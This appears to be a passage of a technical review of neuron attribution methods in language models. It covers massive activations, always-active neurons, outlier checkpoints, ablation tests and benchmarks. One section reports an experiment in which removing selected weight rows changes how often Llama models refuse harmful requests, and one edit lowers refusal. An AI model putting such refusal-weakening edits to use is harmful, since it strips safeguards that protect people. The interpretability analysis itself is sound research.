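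When both languages were present from the start, the correlation between language distance and overlap was 0.12 and not significant. It was −0.23 when English was added after 16,000 steps, and stayed between −0.23 and −0.26 when English was added later. When Issam and colleagues put a translation into the first language before each English sentence, it reached −0.37. A correlation of −0.37 means that distance accounts for about 14% of the variation in rank, though they write that similarity between languages "physically dictates" the overlap.

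The pairs are again not independent. Each of the 15 models appears in 14 of the 105 pairs, so one unusual model affects 14 points. Significance tests that treat the pairs as independent will overstate the correlation's significance. A better test would shuffle the 15 languages many times and recompute the correlation each time.

Comparing neurons by index across separately trained models makes sense only if the models start from the same random weights. Issam and colleagues describe their models as independently initialised, but they measure the overlap between untrained models with identical seeds and remove its influence from the correlation.

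They also counted the units that each model uses both with and without the preceding translation, and correlated this count with the first language's distance from English, using one point per model. The correlation was −0.86 with English arriving after 16,000 steps. After 48,000 steps it had weakened to −0.51, which is just short of significance with 15 points.

Ablating the selected units by setting them to zero lowered accuracy on the grammar test by up to 3%, compared with less than 1% for random units. When the translation was present, ablating units used both with and without the translation lowered accuracy more than twice as much as ablating an equal number of units used only with it.

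The choice of unit affected the result of this test. When Issam and colleagues selected output dimensions of whole layers, as in the BLOOM study, and tested English sentences without a translation, removing the selected dimensions did little more damage than removing random ones. The models and selection method differ from those in the BLOOM study, but the result is a reason to test that study's shared dimensions by ablation too.

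In their ablations, Issam and colleagues measured how much more harmful it was to remove the selected units when the translation was present. For attention units, this difference correlated with linguistic distance (−0.73 when English arrived last), but for feed-forward neurons they found no significant correlation at any stage. The link between overlap and linguistic distance comes from counts that combine both kinds of unit, so it doesn't show that feed-forward neurons carry the influence of one language on another.

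## How do outliers arise when the method changes?

An outlier can be a neuron that scores far above the others, or a model, checkpoint, language or task that lies far from the trend in a correlation. Changing the attribution method can create or remove either kind.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

A few values inside a transformer are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value in the residual stream whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produced at most four massive activations among roughly 40,000 values. They always fell in the same two output dimensions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

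Massive activations barely depend on the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting them to zero in the layer where they first appear lowered the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their averages had almost no effect. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses them as constants, like the bias term b in y = Wx + b.

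Outlier dimensions have large values on many tokens instead of a few. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) credits Timkey and van Schijndel with first reporting dimensions with extremely large activations, in GPT-2 in 2021. Sun, Chen and colleagues used a later definition, which requires values above 6 on more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of layers. They found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained massive activations.

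Hidden units in the feed-forward blocks create the massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them to one or two early blocks, which add the extreme values to the residual stream. One or a few late blocks then cancel these values by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, some hidden units in these blocks have two nearly parallel input vectors and an unusually large entry in their value vector. When a token's vector points in the same direction as the input vectors, the gate term and the linear term are both large, and their product grows with the square of the match.

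The largest activation varies enormously between recent models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, examined 24 checkpoints from eight families. The largest values they list run from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B-it. Parameter count explains little of this variation, since the value for Qwen3.5-27B is only 167. They count 20 of the 24 checkpoints as having massive activations, which may be slightly too many, because the values they list for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B are only about 60 and 740 times the median.

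### How different scores treat a massive activation

Ranking by average absolute activation will usually put these dimensions at the top, but the result depends on text length. On a 20-token prompt, a single value of 2,557 adds about 128 to its dimension's average. On a text of 4,096 tokens, the same value adds only about 0.6, and the dimension may no longer stand out. Ranking by the highest activation in the prompt puts the dimension first at any length.

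The difference between two averages cancels a constant only if both groups of words contain the constant equally often. Suppose a researcher compares 100 determiners with 100 other words, and two of the determiners but only one of the other words are the first token of their text. The averages for the massive dimension then differ by about 26, while a dimension that is 1 for determiners and 0 for all other words scores only 1. The massive dimension therefore looks like an excellent detector of determiners, although it only responds to the start of a text.

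Probes trained on unstandardised activations have a related problem. To change a probe's prediction by a given amount, a dimension that varies by 141 needs less than 1/280 of the weight of one that varies by 0.5. The penalty on large weights therefore does little to stop the probe from using the massive dimension, even if its variation is mostly noise. But a ranking by weight can put this dimension near the bottom, because its weight is so small. In the invented network, the neuron with the larger scale ranked first under an L1 or L2 penalty, but there all three neurons carried exactly the same signal. Large values also slow gradient descent, since a step size small enough for the massive dimension is far too small for the others.

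Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation removes the advantage of scale, but it can hide a real signal. If one word in 100 has a value of 2,557 and the rest are near zero, the standard deviation is about 254. Suppose the dimension also varies with grammatical number on the other words, differing by 1 between singular and plural. After standardisation, that difference is 0.004. Dividing by the range instead, as Fan and colleagues did in one test, shrinks it to 0.0004.

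Gradients can miss a massive activation because of normalisation, the step that divides each token's vector by its root mean square before the next block reads it. Take a simplified vector with 4,096 entries, one of them 2,557 and the others about 0.3 in size:

| Massive entry before normalisation | Massive entry after normalisation | Other entries after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,557 | 64 | 0.0075 |
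| 5,114 (doubled) | 64 | 0.0038 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

Doubling the massive entry hardly changes what the next block receives, so the gradient is close to zero. Gradient times activation predicts that zeroing the entry would lower its normalised value by about 0.004, but the value actually falls by 64. Zeroing the entry also makes the other normalised entries more than 100 times as large, which helps explain why zeroing these massive values wrecks the model. This is an extreme case of the saturation problem. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a wider effect, in which a large value suppresses the whole gradient at that token because normalisation shrinks gradients in proportion to the size of the vector.

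RelP treats normalisation's scaling factor as a constant, so with a zero reference it predicts the full drop of 64. If later layers use that entry, RelP will rank it near the top and gradient times activation near the bottom.

Scores that compare two prompts leave out whatever is equally active in both, which usually includes a massive activation on the first token. In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so "The parents" and "The parent" produce identical activations on the word "The".

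A few extreme dimensions can reverse the agreement between two methods. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) showed this in *GlobEnc* for attribution scores given to input words in BERT. On a sentiment task, one version of their score had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with a gradient score. Including the first of the two normalisation steps in each layer lowered the correlation to −0.21, and including both raised it to 0.77. Each step multiplies the dimensions by learned weights, a few of which are extreme, and the extreme weights of the two steps tend to have opposite effects. Modarressi and colleagues suspect that these effects partly cancel out when the score includes both steps.

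### Neurons that are always active

Two recent studies of Llama 3.1 8B set aside neurons that rank highly on almost any text. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* sets aside 17, which it calls "always on" neurons. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 by hand because these appeared in the study's circuits for every dataset and at many token positions.

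Arora and colleagues needed this filter when they used RelP with zero as the reference to find circuits for tasks such as naming a state's capital. Their main subject–verb experiments contrast two prompts, which removes neurons with a constant activation without a filter.

The two lists agree unusually well. Of the four always-on neurons that the community study names in the layers of its "an" community, three are also among Arora and colleagues' 12: neuron 4,786 of layer 2, neuron 7,012 of layer 5 and neuron 4,208 of layer 13. The studies used different scores, and one used the base model while the other used the version trained to follow instructions. Both scores multiply an activation by some form of gradient, but this much overlap among 458,752 neurons is not chance. The neurons that different methods identify most reliably may therefore be the least informative about any particular task.

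Leaving always-active neurons in the lists inflates overlaps. If the lists for two tasks contain 100 neurons each and share only the 17 always-active ones, their Jaccard overlap is 0.09, hundreds of times the chance value. These neurons can also raise the overlap between two methods' lists even when the lists have no task-specific neurons in common.

Results also depend on how researchers treat these neurons after removing them from the lists. The community study kept them active when it removed the other neurons in a layer. In the six layers of the "an" community, keeping only the four always-on neurons gave a median divergence of 3.15 from the model's normal predictions. Also keeping the six community members reduced it to 0.053. The always-on neurons therefore don't handle the choice after "an" by themselves. The test shows that the six community neurons are enough when the four always-on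 neurons stay active, but not that they would be enough without them. Removing all ten would be a poor test of the six, because it might break the model for unrelated reasons, as zeroing massive activations does.

The study used the same 17 neurons when it compared eight scores. That could put activation-only scores at a disadvantage, because a different set of neurons may have high raw activations on every prompt and fill the five places per layer. But this probably isn't the main reason these scores did badly. Standardising the activations should remove neurons that rank highly only because of their scale, yet it did not raise coverage.

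Always-active neurons probably do not create massive activations, or at least most of them do not. The community study covered only the last token of each prompt, but massive activations occur mainly on the first token and on punctuation.

### How one model or language ends up far from the trend

An outlier neuron can make its whole model an outlier when models are compared. Suppose a researcher correlates the largest activation with test scores across models of about 27 billion parameters. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the largest activation in Gemma-3-27B-it is more than 4,000 times that in Qwen3.5-27B, so Gemma's test score would largely determine the correlation.

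Comparing checkpoints of one model is no safer. In Ling-mini, the largest activation rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion, so it would correlate with any ability that improved over the same period. The increase is unlikely to have caused such an improvement, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations without making their models worse at predicting text.

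A method can also fail on one architecture. In each of the two Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG selected nearly the same MLP blocks for every task, so in a comparison across models, both would have very high overlap between tasks, whatever their abilities.

Thresholds can leave one language or task with almost no neurons. LAPE selected only 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. A list of 61 can't have a Jaccard overlap above about 0.10 with a list of 600, so English would seem to share little with every other language. In a study of transfer from English, this would lower every overlap.

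The definition of massive activations shows a threshold effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a peak of 7,968, but Chen and colleagues count it as having no massive activations because that is only about 570 times its median of 13.9. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a much lower peak, 3,248, but passes because its median is 1.84. Qwen3.5-0.8B also counts as having none, but its largest activation is small. Counting massive activations per model would therefore give zero for both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, despite the large difference in their peaks.

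### The collapsed BLOOM checkpoints

Some outliers come from a problem with the model rather than the attribution method. In their BLOOM study of shared neurons and cross-lingual transfer, Wang and colleagues found almost no overlap in neurons between languages at the step-600,000 checkpoint of the 560-million-parameter model and the step-400,000 checkpoint of the 1.1-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on English, both checkpoints gave mostly random answers in other languages and also did worse in English.

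Wang and colleagues mention a checkpointing error as a possible cause. This is plausible because the released files had other problems. For example, the files for steps 10,000 and 500,000 of the smallest model were duplicates. The finished version of that model also has substantial overlap for number and gender, so the collapse doesn't seem to have lasted. But Wang and colleagues favour the explanation that small multilingual models can pass through bad configurations during training, and they cite earlier work that found a similar drop in checkpoints of XLM-R.

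In either case, the published correlations include both collapsed checkpoints. The 1.7-billion-parameter model is the only one without a collapse and the only one with weak correlations between average overlap and average performance (0.395 and 0.258). We would expect this if the collapsed checkpoints produced the strong correlations in the smaller models, but with only four checkpoints it could easily be chance. The correlations by language are stronger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which is evidence that some relationship exists without a collapse, although their data points are not independent.

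The largest model may not be more stable either, since a collapse that began and ended between two of its four checkpoints would have gone unnoticed.

### How a single point creates a correlation

Invented numbers show how much one collapsed checkpoint can do. Suppose five healthy checkpoints have these values:

| Neuron overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 0.34 | 0.60 |
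| 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 0.38 | 0.62 |

Their correlation is exactly 0. Adding a broken checkpoint with an overlap of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0.33, chance level for three possible answers, raises Pearson's correlation to 0.97, with a p-value of about 0.002. This happens because the new point has high leverage. It lies so far from the others that the best-fitting line must pass close to it, and the other five act almost like a single point at the opposite end.

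Spearman's correlation rises only to 0.44 because it reflects the broken checkpoint's rank as lowest on both measures, not how far it falls below the others. The whole 0.44 still comes from that checkpoint, since Spearman's correlation for the other five is also 0.

A failed method can hide a correlation because it lowers only the neuron measure, whereas a broken model lowers both measures and creates one. Suppose the accuracies of the five healthy checkpoints were 0.50, 0.53, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.62, and correlated perfectly with the neuron measure. If we add a sixth checkpoint that works well, with an accuracy of 0.60, but for which the method finds no shared neurons, Pearson's correlation falls from 1 to −0.17.

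### Telling an artefact from a real exception

The quickest check is to leave out each point in turn and recompute the correlation. In the first example, the correlation stays between 0.97 and 0.99 when any one healthy checkpoint is left out, but drops to 0 without the broken one. This shows that the result depends on one point, but not what is wrong with that point. A large gap between Pearson's and Spearman's correlations is also a warning that the result may depend on an outlier.

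To find the cause, researchers need new measurements at the suspicious point. One is a second attribution method, preferably of a different type, because two similar methods may fail together. Another is the model's performance on tasks unrelated to the claim. These are the results to expect:

| Cause | Second method at that point | Model's general performance |
|---|---|---|
| The method fails on this architecture | Ordinary value | Normal |
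| The threshold leaves too few neurons | Ordinary value, as does the first method with a looser threshold | Normal |
| The model is broken | Also extreme | Poor |
| Real exception | Also extreme | Normal |

On the available data, the BLOOM checkpoints fit the row for a broken model, because they also got worse in English, where no transfer is involved. The low overlap has not yet been confirmed with a second method. One option is mean difference, which takes little compute because it needs no training. Testing how well the checkpoints predict ordinary text before fine-tuning would show whether they were already damaged.

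Deleting the outlier doesn't solve the problem. A threshold that leaves one language with five neurons may leave another with fifty, and that language's overlap will also be unreliable, though less visibly. When the threshold is the cause, the solution is to change it for all languages and repeat the analysis. A real exception should stay in because it is evidence against the claim. Researchers who delete points after seeing the correlation may also unintentionally keep the ones that suit their hypothesis.

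Deleting the outlier also leaves less data and a narrower range. Without its collapsed checkpoint, the smallest BLOOM model has five checkpoints left, so only a correlation above 0.88 is significant at the 5% level. In the invented example, the remaining overlaps run only from 0.30 to 0.38, and a correlation of 0 within that range doesn't rule out a relationship over a wider one. Adding healthy checkpoints with overlaps between 0 and 0.30, perhaps from early in training, would be much more informative than deleting the outlier. Until such data exist, researchers can report the correlation with and without the outlier and explain what they know about its cause.

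## Can interventions or combined methods settle which neurons matter?

Researchers can test a ranking by changing the neurons at its top or bottom and measuring the effect on the model. These tests are good at exposing bad rankings but much worse at identifying a single correct one, because changing quite different neurons can have the same effect.

### Removing the bottom and the top of a ranking

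In a standard test, researchers first remove the lowest-ranked units, which should do little damage if the ranking is right. They then restore the model and remove the same number of the highest-ranked units, which should do a lot of damage. The validity gap is the damage from removing the top units minus the damage from removing the bottom units, and it should be about zero for random scores.

Eswar and colleagues applied this test to seven scores in five models: three sizes of Llama, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They removed rows of weight matrices by setting the weights to zero, without retraining the model afterwards. They compared these scores:

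- random numbers
- magnitude, the average absolute weight in the row
- Wanda, summed over the weights in the row
- mean activation, the average absolute value of the row's output
- LRP
- integrated gradients, with zero as the reference and 16 steps
- the average of a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients

The last five need text, so the researchers used 128 short samples from Wikipedia. They measured damage by perplexity on other Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, or roughly the number of tokens the model is undecided between. The intact Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6, while a model that guessed at random among Llama's tokens would have one of about 128,000.

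The table shows the results of removing 30% of the rows of Llama-3.1-8B. Rank stability is the Spearman correlation between a method's ranking from 8 samples and its ranking from 128.

| Score | Rank stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,000 | 645,000 | 0.8 |
| Magnitude | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 1.9 |
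| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,000 | 976,000 | 2.7 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 140,000 | 931,000 | 6.7 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 10,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 | 14,300 |
| Rank average | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 | 23,300 |

Eswar and colleagues conclude that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid ranking. Ranking rows by mean activation gives almost the final order after only eight samples, but removing the lowest-ranked rows leaves the model no better than blind guessing. LRP is the least stable of the five methods and has the largest gap. Wanda, the most stable, got worse with more text. Perplexity after removing its lowest-ranked rows rose from 197,000 with 8 samples to 360,000 with 128.

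Mean activation also differs systematically from the attribution methods. Its ranking correlates at −0.36 with LRP's and at −0.44 with that of integrated gradients, so it tends to give low ranks to neurons that they rank highly.

The gap is a poor summary because it subtracts perplexities, so the damage at the bottom barely affects it. A perplexity of 66 rather than 830 there makes no visible difference to a gap of millions. LRP has the largest gap in only two of the five models, and in Qwen3-8B both magnitude and mean activation have larger ones. In Gemma-3-12B, random scores have a gap of −3 billion, more than a thousand times the size of LRP's gap of 2.4 million.

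Dividing the two perplexities is more informative because the logarithm of the ratio is the difference in average prediction error. By this measure, LRP, integrated gradients and their average beat the other four scores in every model. Their lowest ratio is 211, while the random ratios range from 0.05 to 1.5. LRP comes first only in Llama-3.2-1B.

Whether mean activation outperforms the attribution methods also depends on how many rows researchers remove. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the lowest 10% by mean activation left average accuracy on eight tests at 69.2%, the same as in the intact model, which suggests that the model hardly uses those rows for text. Using the three attribution methods to choose the rows lowered accuracy to between 58.5% and 65.2%. At 20%, accuracy fell to 29.2% with mean activation and stayed higher with all three attribution methods.

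### Did the methods find rows or only layers?

A method could do well in this test by choosing the right layers, even if its choice of rows within them were no better than random. Eswar and colleagues therefore also removed random rows, with the same number per layer as each method had selected. This control gives very different results for LRP and integrated gradients:

| Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
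|---|---|---|
| LRP | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows in LRP's layers | 459 | 649 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 229 |
| Random rows in the layers of integrated gradients | 1,301 | 3,239 |

Random rows from the layers LRP chose did less damage than the rows LRP chose. LRP's advantage over mean activation at the bottom of the ranking therefore comes from its choice of layers. This supports a pattern claim about which layers contain unimportant rows, but not an identity claim about which rows are unimportant. Integrated gradients beat its control by a factor of more than ten in both models, so it does pick out individual rows.

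At the top of the ranking, the two methods' own selections did more damage than their controls in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the perplexities were nearly equal (37 million against 35 million for LRP, and 27 million against 26 million for integrated gradients). Random guessing would give a far lower perplexity than any of these, so they mainly show that the model is broken.

### Two lists that both increase refusal

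Eswar and colleagues then tested whether the scores can find rows tied to one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They compared harmful prompts with matched harmless ones, kept the rows that the model needs for ordinary text, and removed rows that seemed to favour compliance. Removing these rows should make the model refuse more often.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the two attribution methods and their average raised refusal of requests about hate and crime from at most 49% to between 82% and 95%, while refusal of the matched harmless prompts stayed at or below 8%. Mean activation instead lowered refusal of hate requests from 49% to 12%. As side effects of the edits, refusal of harmless prompts that look harmful rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%, and accuracy on maths problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points in the hate and crime edits.

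LRP and integrated gradients achieved this with largely different rows. For the general language test, their selections of 30% of rows had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5. The published range of 0.63 to 0.68 is higher because it includes pairs in which one ranking is the average of the other two. For refusal, their top 1% had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.03 to 0.06, so they shared 6% to 11% of their rows. Chance explains little of this drop, since agreement on Kuncheva's chance-corrected index also falls, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.05–0.10.

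Eswar and colleagues infer that refusal is redundant and that their edit is one of many that would work. They call a method faithful if the rows it selects are sufficient to produce the effect and do better than random rows in the same layers. They do not claim that the rows are necessary or unique. This standard is reasonable for editing a model but too weak to justify calling a set of neurons "the refusal neurons".

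"Redundant" may not be the best description, though. If one set of rows were a backup for the other, removing only one would change nothing, as with neurons B and C in the invented network. Here, removing either set changes the outcome. The choice between refusing and complying may be more like a balance with both sets on the same side, so that removing either can tip it.

The shared rows could also account for part of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% contains about 13,800 rows, and the two lists for hate share about 1,500 of them. Removing only the shared rows, and then only the others, would show how independent the two solutions are.

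Layer-matched controls support the choice of rows in this experiment. Eswar and colleagues compared LRP's edit of Llama-3.1-8B with three random sets per type of request:

| Type of request | Share of rows removed | Refusal, LRP's rows | Refusal, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
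| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

The medical and legal results are the least informative, although they look the most impressive. LRP's edit avoids rows that the model needs for ordinary text, but the random sets don't. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing a random 10% of rows raised perplexity from 13 to about 7,000, and a model in that state can't write a refusal. Random rows that matter equally little for ordinary text would be a fairer control. The results for smaller edits are more convincing, because removing 1% or 2% of rows does much less general damage.

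Neither method is better everywhere. In the two smallest Llama models, integrated gradients produced more refusals in nine of ten comparisons. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method did so in five of the ten comparisons. Eswar and colleagues attribute this difference between models to architecture, but integrated gradients also loses its advantage in the larger Llama model, so size could be the reason. Some of the margins are also tiny, such as 66.6% against 66.2% on 500 prompts.

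The methods also support different claims about where the important neurons are. In Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's top rows for hate are in the last third of the layers, while 40% of integrated gradients' top rows are in the first third. A researcher using only LRP could conclude that the decision is computed late, and one using only integrated gradients could conclude that it is computed early. In Qwen3-8B, LRP's rows for hate and crime have an overlap of 0.445, but the two methods' rows for hate have an overlap of only 0.049. As with Li and Subramani's components, changing the method alters the selection more than changing the task does.

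### Benchmarks for attribution methods

A test with a known answer would avoid some of these problems. Chang and colleagues built one in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024). They trained new text into a small, chosen set of weights and checked whether each method could find those weights. They also ran a removal test on text that models had memorised in ordinary training, and the two tests ranked five methods consistently. Ordinary training may still store information differently, so a method that finds the planted weights won't necessarily work elsewhere.

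The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses behaviours that models learned by themselves. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses the part of the benchmark that tests how well methods locate important components. That part covers twelve model-task combinations, using four models and tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The components are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, or the connections between them.

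The benchmark keeps the top-ranked units and replaces the activations of all the others with those from a paired prompt that has a different answer. It then measures how much of the normal gap between the two answers remains, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means all. It repeats this for ten set sizes from 0.1% to 100% of units and takes the area under the resulting curve.

In their own runs on the benchmark's validation data, Arora, Acharya and colleagues obtained these average scores for heads and MLP blocks:

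| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Patching one unit at a time, denoising | 0.28 |
| RelP | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| Patching one unit at a time, noising | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

A random ranking scores about 0.25. Patching one unit at a time measures each unit's effect exactly, yet it scores lower than integrated gradients with ten steps. In the denoising direction, it scores barely higher than random. Knowing the exact effect of each unit is evidently not enough to choose a set of units that works well together.

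RelP's position is surprising because Arora, Wu and colleagues report that it was the best method on the same benchmark, and the two studies share a lead author. Implementation details can matter a great deal, as shown by the jump from 0.82 to 1.30 with five more steps. A method's rank on a benchmark is therefore not very robust.

Arora, Wu and colleagues used two measures to compare the individual neurons that RelP and integrated gradients select for subject–verb agreement. Faithfulness is the share of the normal gap between verb forms that remains when all neurons except the selected ones are set to their average activations. Completeness is the share that remains when only the selected neurons are set to their averages. A perfect set scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. RelP came close to both scores with about 200 neurons, and integrated gradients needed more.

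A completeness test gives evidence about uniqueness that the refusal experiment could not. If the behaviour disappears without these 200 neurons, the rest contain no complete backup, so any other sufficient set would normally have to include some of the 200. The exception is a backup whose effect other neurons cancel out. A good completeness score still doesn't show that all 200 are needed.

### Methods do best on the tests they resemble

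Matryoshka attribution learns its ranking of units by gradient descent. Each training step draws a set size k at random, softly replaces the activations of units outside the current top k, and adjusts the scores to widen the gap between the right and wrong answers. After one step of plain gradient descent, the scores are on average a version of integrated gradients. With more training, they fit the benchmark's test more closely, because the test also replaces everything outside the top k and measures the same gap.

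Arora, Acharya and colleagues also tested single feed-forward neurons, each at a given token, in Llama-3.1-8B. They added a second score, compactness, which measures how often the model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small sets. These are averages over four agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks:

| Method | Benchmark score | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.02 |
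| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Node Pruning (learned mask) | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| DBM (learned mask) | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka, standard | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, with more training on small sets | 3.90 | 0.62 |

Node Pruning and DBM learn which units to keep at one set size. They score much higher than integrated gradients on the benchmark but do much worse on compactness. The benchmark score weights every percentage point of set size equally, so sets of up to 1% of neurons account for less than a hundredth of the range. Most neuron attribution findings concern sets of that size.

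A benchmark score above 1 is also odd, because it means part of the model favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. A method can score above 1 by leaving out neurons that make the right answer less likely. These neurons matter to the model's behaviour too, but a method scores higher on the benchmark if it ranks them last.

Earlier research found arithmetic neurons in layer 18 of this model, so the methods can be checked against those neurons without using the benchmark's score. Integrated gradients and Matryoshka attribution ranked these neurons highly, but DBM and Node Pruning found no more of them than a random ranking would. Matryoshka attribution also did no better than random when one setting in its training algorithm was left at its default value.

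Which attribution method does best also depends on which units the test replaces and what values it replaces them with, so a comparison is valid only for those choices. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained their method by replacing the top-ranked units instead of the rest, it did worse on the usual test and better on a test that replaced the top-ranked units. When they replaced activations with zero rather than with values from another prompt, methods based on integrated gradients lost much of their advantage, and AttnLRP did much better than one of them.

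### Damage from unfamiliar activations

Removing units can push a model into states that never occurred in training, where it may fail for reasons unrelated to what the units normally do. Eswar and colleagues argue that their test avoids this problem because both halves remove the same number of rows, so general damage cancels out in the gap. It would cancel out if damage simply added up, but removing two sets of the same size can disturb a model to very different degrees. Removing rows with large outputs changes the later layers' inputs more, whatever information those rows carry.

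Their other arguments are stronger. Random removal produces no consistent advantage for either half of the ranking. In the refusal experiment, layer-matched random rows did not reproduce the effect, and perplexity stayed close to normal on the smaller edits. A broken model could not pass a test that requires it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

Some researchers retrain the model after each removal so that it can adapt. This deals with the unusual states that removal causes, but it may not show which neurons the original model relied on, since a retrained model may learn to do without them. Patching with values from a similar prompt is usually a better compromise. Each value is one the neuron takes on a real prompt, although the combination of values may still be unusual.

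### Does agreement signal truth?

If two methods make different mistakes, neurons selected by both should be the safest choices. Fan and colleagues' voting measures and the audit's rank average both depend on this idea.

But the methods' mistakes have to be independent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lists of attention rows chosen by magnitude, Wanda and mean activation overlap by 0.72 on average, more than the 0.50 between LRP and integrated gradients. Yet all three fail the removal test. They agree because each measures some form of size, and a vote among the audit's methods could easily have selected the rows on their lists.

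Eswar and colleagues tested several ways of combining LRP and integrated gradients. The table gives perplexity after removing rows from the bottom or the top 30% of the rankings, with the highest-ranked rows in millions:

| Rows removed | Llama, lowest | Llama, highest | Qwen, lowest | Qwen, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 830 | 8.3 | 724 | 37 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1.4 | 229 | 27 |
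| Rank average | 66 | 1.5 | 187 | 28 |
| LRP averaged with shuffled ranks | 119 | 2.0 | 276 | 41 |
| On both lists | 11 | 1.4 | 21 | 0.16 |
| Only on LRP's list | 28 | 3.3 | 63 | 59 |
| Only on the list of integrated gradients | 28 | 1.9 | 42 | 16 |

Averaging the rankings from LRP and integrated gradients usually helps. In four of the five models, removing the lowest-ranked rows does the least damage when the rank average is used, and in the fifth the average comes close to integrated gradients. But the average can also do worse than both methods it combines. Removing the lowest 10% of rows in Llama-3.2-3B gave a perplexity of 34 with LRP, 26 with integrated gradients and 257 with their average.

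The randomised control shows that part of the benefit does not come from agreement between the methods. Eswar and colleagues averaged LRP's ranks with a shuffled copy of the ranks from integrated gradients, which contains no information about individual rows. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the perplexity at the bottom from 830 to 119, probably because LRP ranks some damaging rows very low and random noise moves some of them off the list. Averaging with the unshuffled ranks lowered it further, to 66. However, the shuffled version does better than the unshuffled one on the gap in both models.

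Rows on both lists seem very safe to remove. Without them, Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 11, barely above the intact model's 10.6. Part of this advantage comes from removing fewer rows than either method's full list contains. Eswar and colleagues don't give the sizes of these sets, but the overlap between the methods implies that about 20% of all rows are on both lists and about 10% are on each method's list alone.

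Eswar and colleagues also report that the rows on which the methods disagree are more informative than those on which they agree, because LRP's exclusive choices beat the rank average at both ends of the ranking. But this comparison also depends on how many rows are removed. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the lowest 10% by rank average gives a perplexity of 16, which is better than the 28 for LRP's exclusive set of about that size. At the top of the ranking, differences in perplexity mean little once the model is broken. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the top 15% by rank average gave a perplexity of 1.8 million, but removing the top 30% gave only 0.8 million.

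The evidence supports the weaker conclusion that a method can be right about a row even when another method disagrees. For each method, removing the rows that it alone ranks lowest does little damage, while removing the rows that it alone ranks highest wrecks the model. Keeping only the neurons that all methods select would therefore discard many correct choices.

These figures also show that the effects of removing rows do not always add up. LRP's list of the lowest 30% consists of rows that are on both lists and rows that are only on LRP's. Removing one group gives a perplexity of 11, and removing the other gives 28. Removing both gives 830, but would give only about 28 if the increases in prediction error added up. Some rows in each group probably compensate for the loss of rows in the other, so whether a row is safe to remove depends on which other rows researchers remove.

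### A check for each kind of claim

For an identity claim, researchers should score the neurons with at least two methods that estimate an effect on the same output in different ways, such as integrated gradients and Matryoshka attribution. They should use the same prompts and select the same number of neurons with each method. They should then compare the overlap between the selected sets with the overlap expected by chance, the overlap between random sets with the same number of neurons per layer, and the overlap between two runs of one method on different prompts.

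The next step is to divide the neurons into those on both lists, those only on the first and those only on the second, and to test equally large samples from each group on new prompts. Researchers should replace the activations of each group while leaving the other neurons unchanged, and then keep the group unchanged while replacing the others. They should use two replacement values and run the same tests on random neurons from the same layers that matter as much for ordinary text as the sampled ones. As in the replication of the hallucination-neuron experiments, the random neurons show how much of the effect any disturbance would cause.

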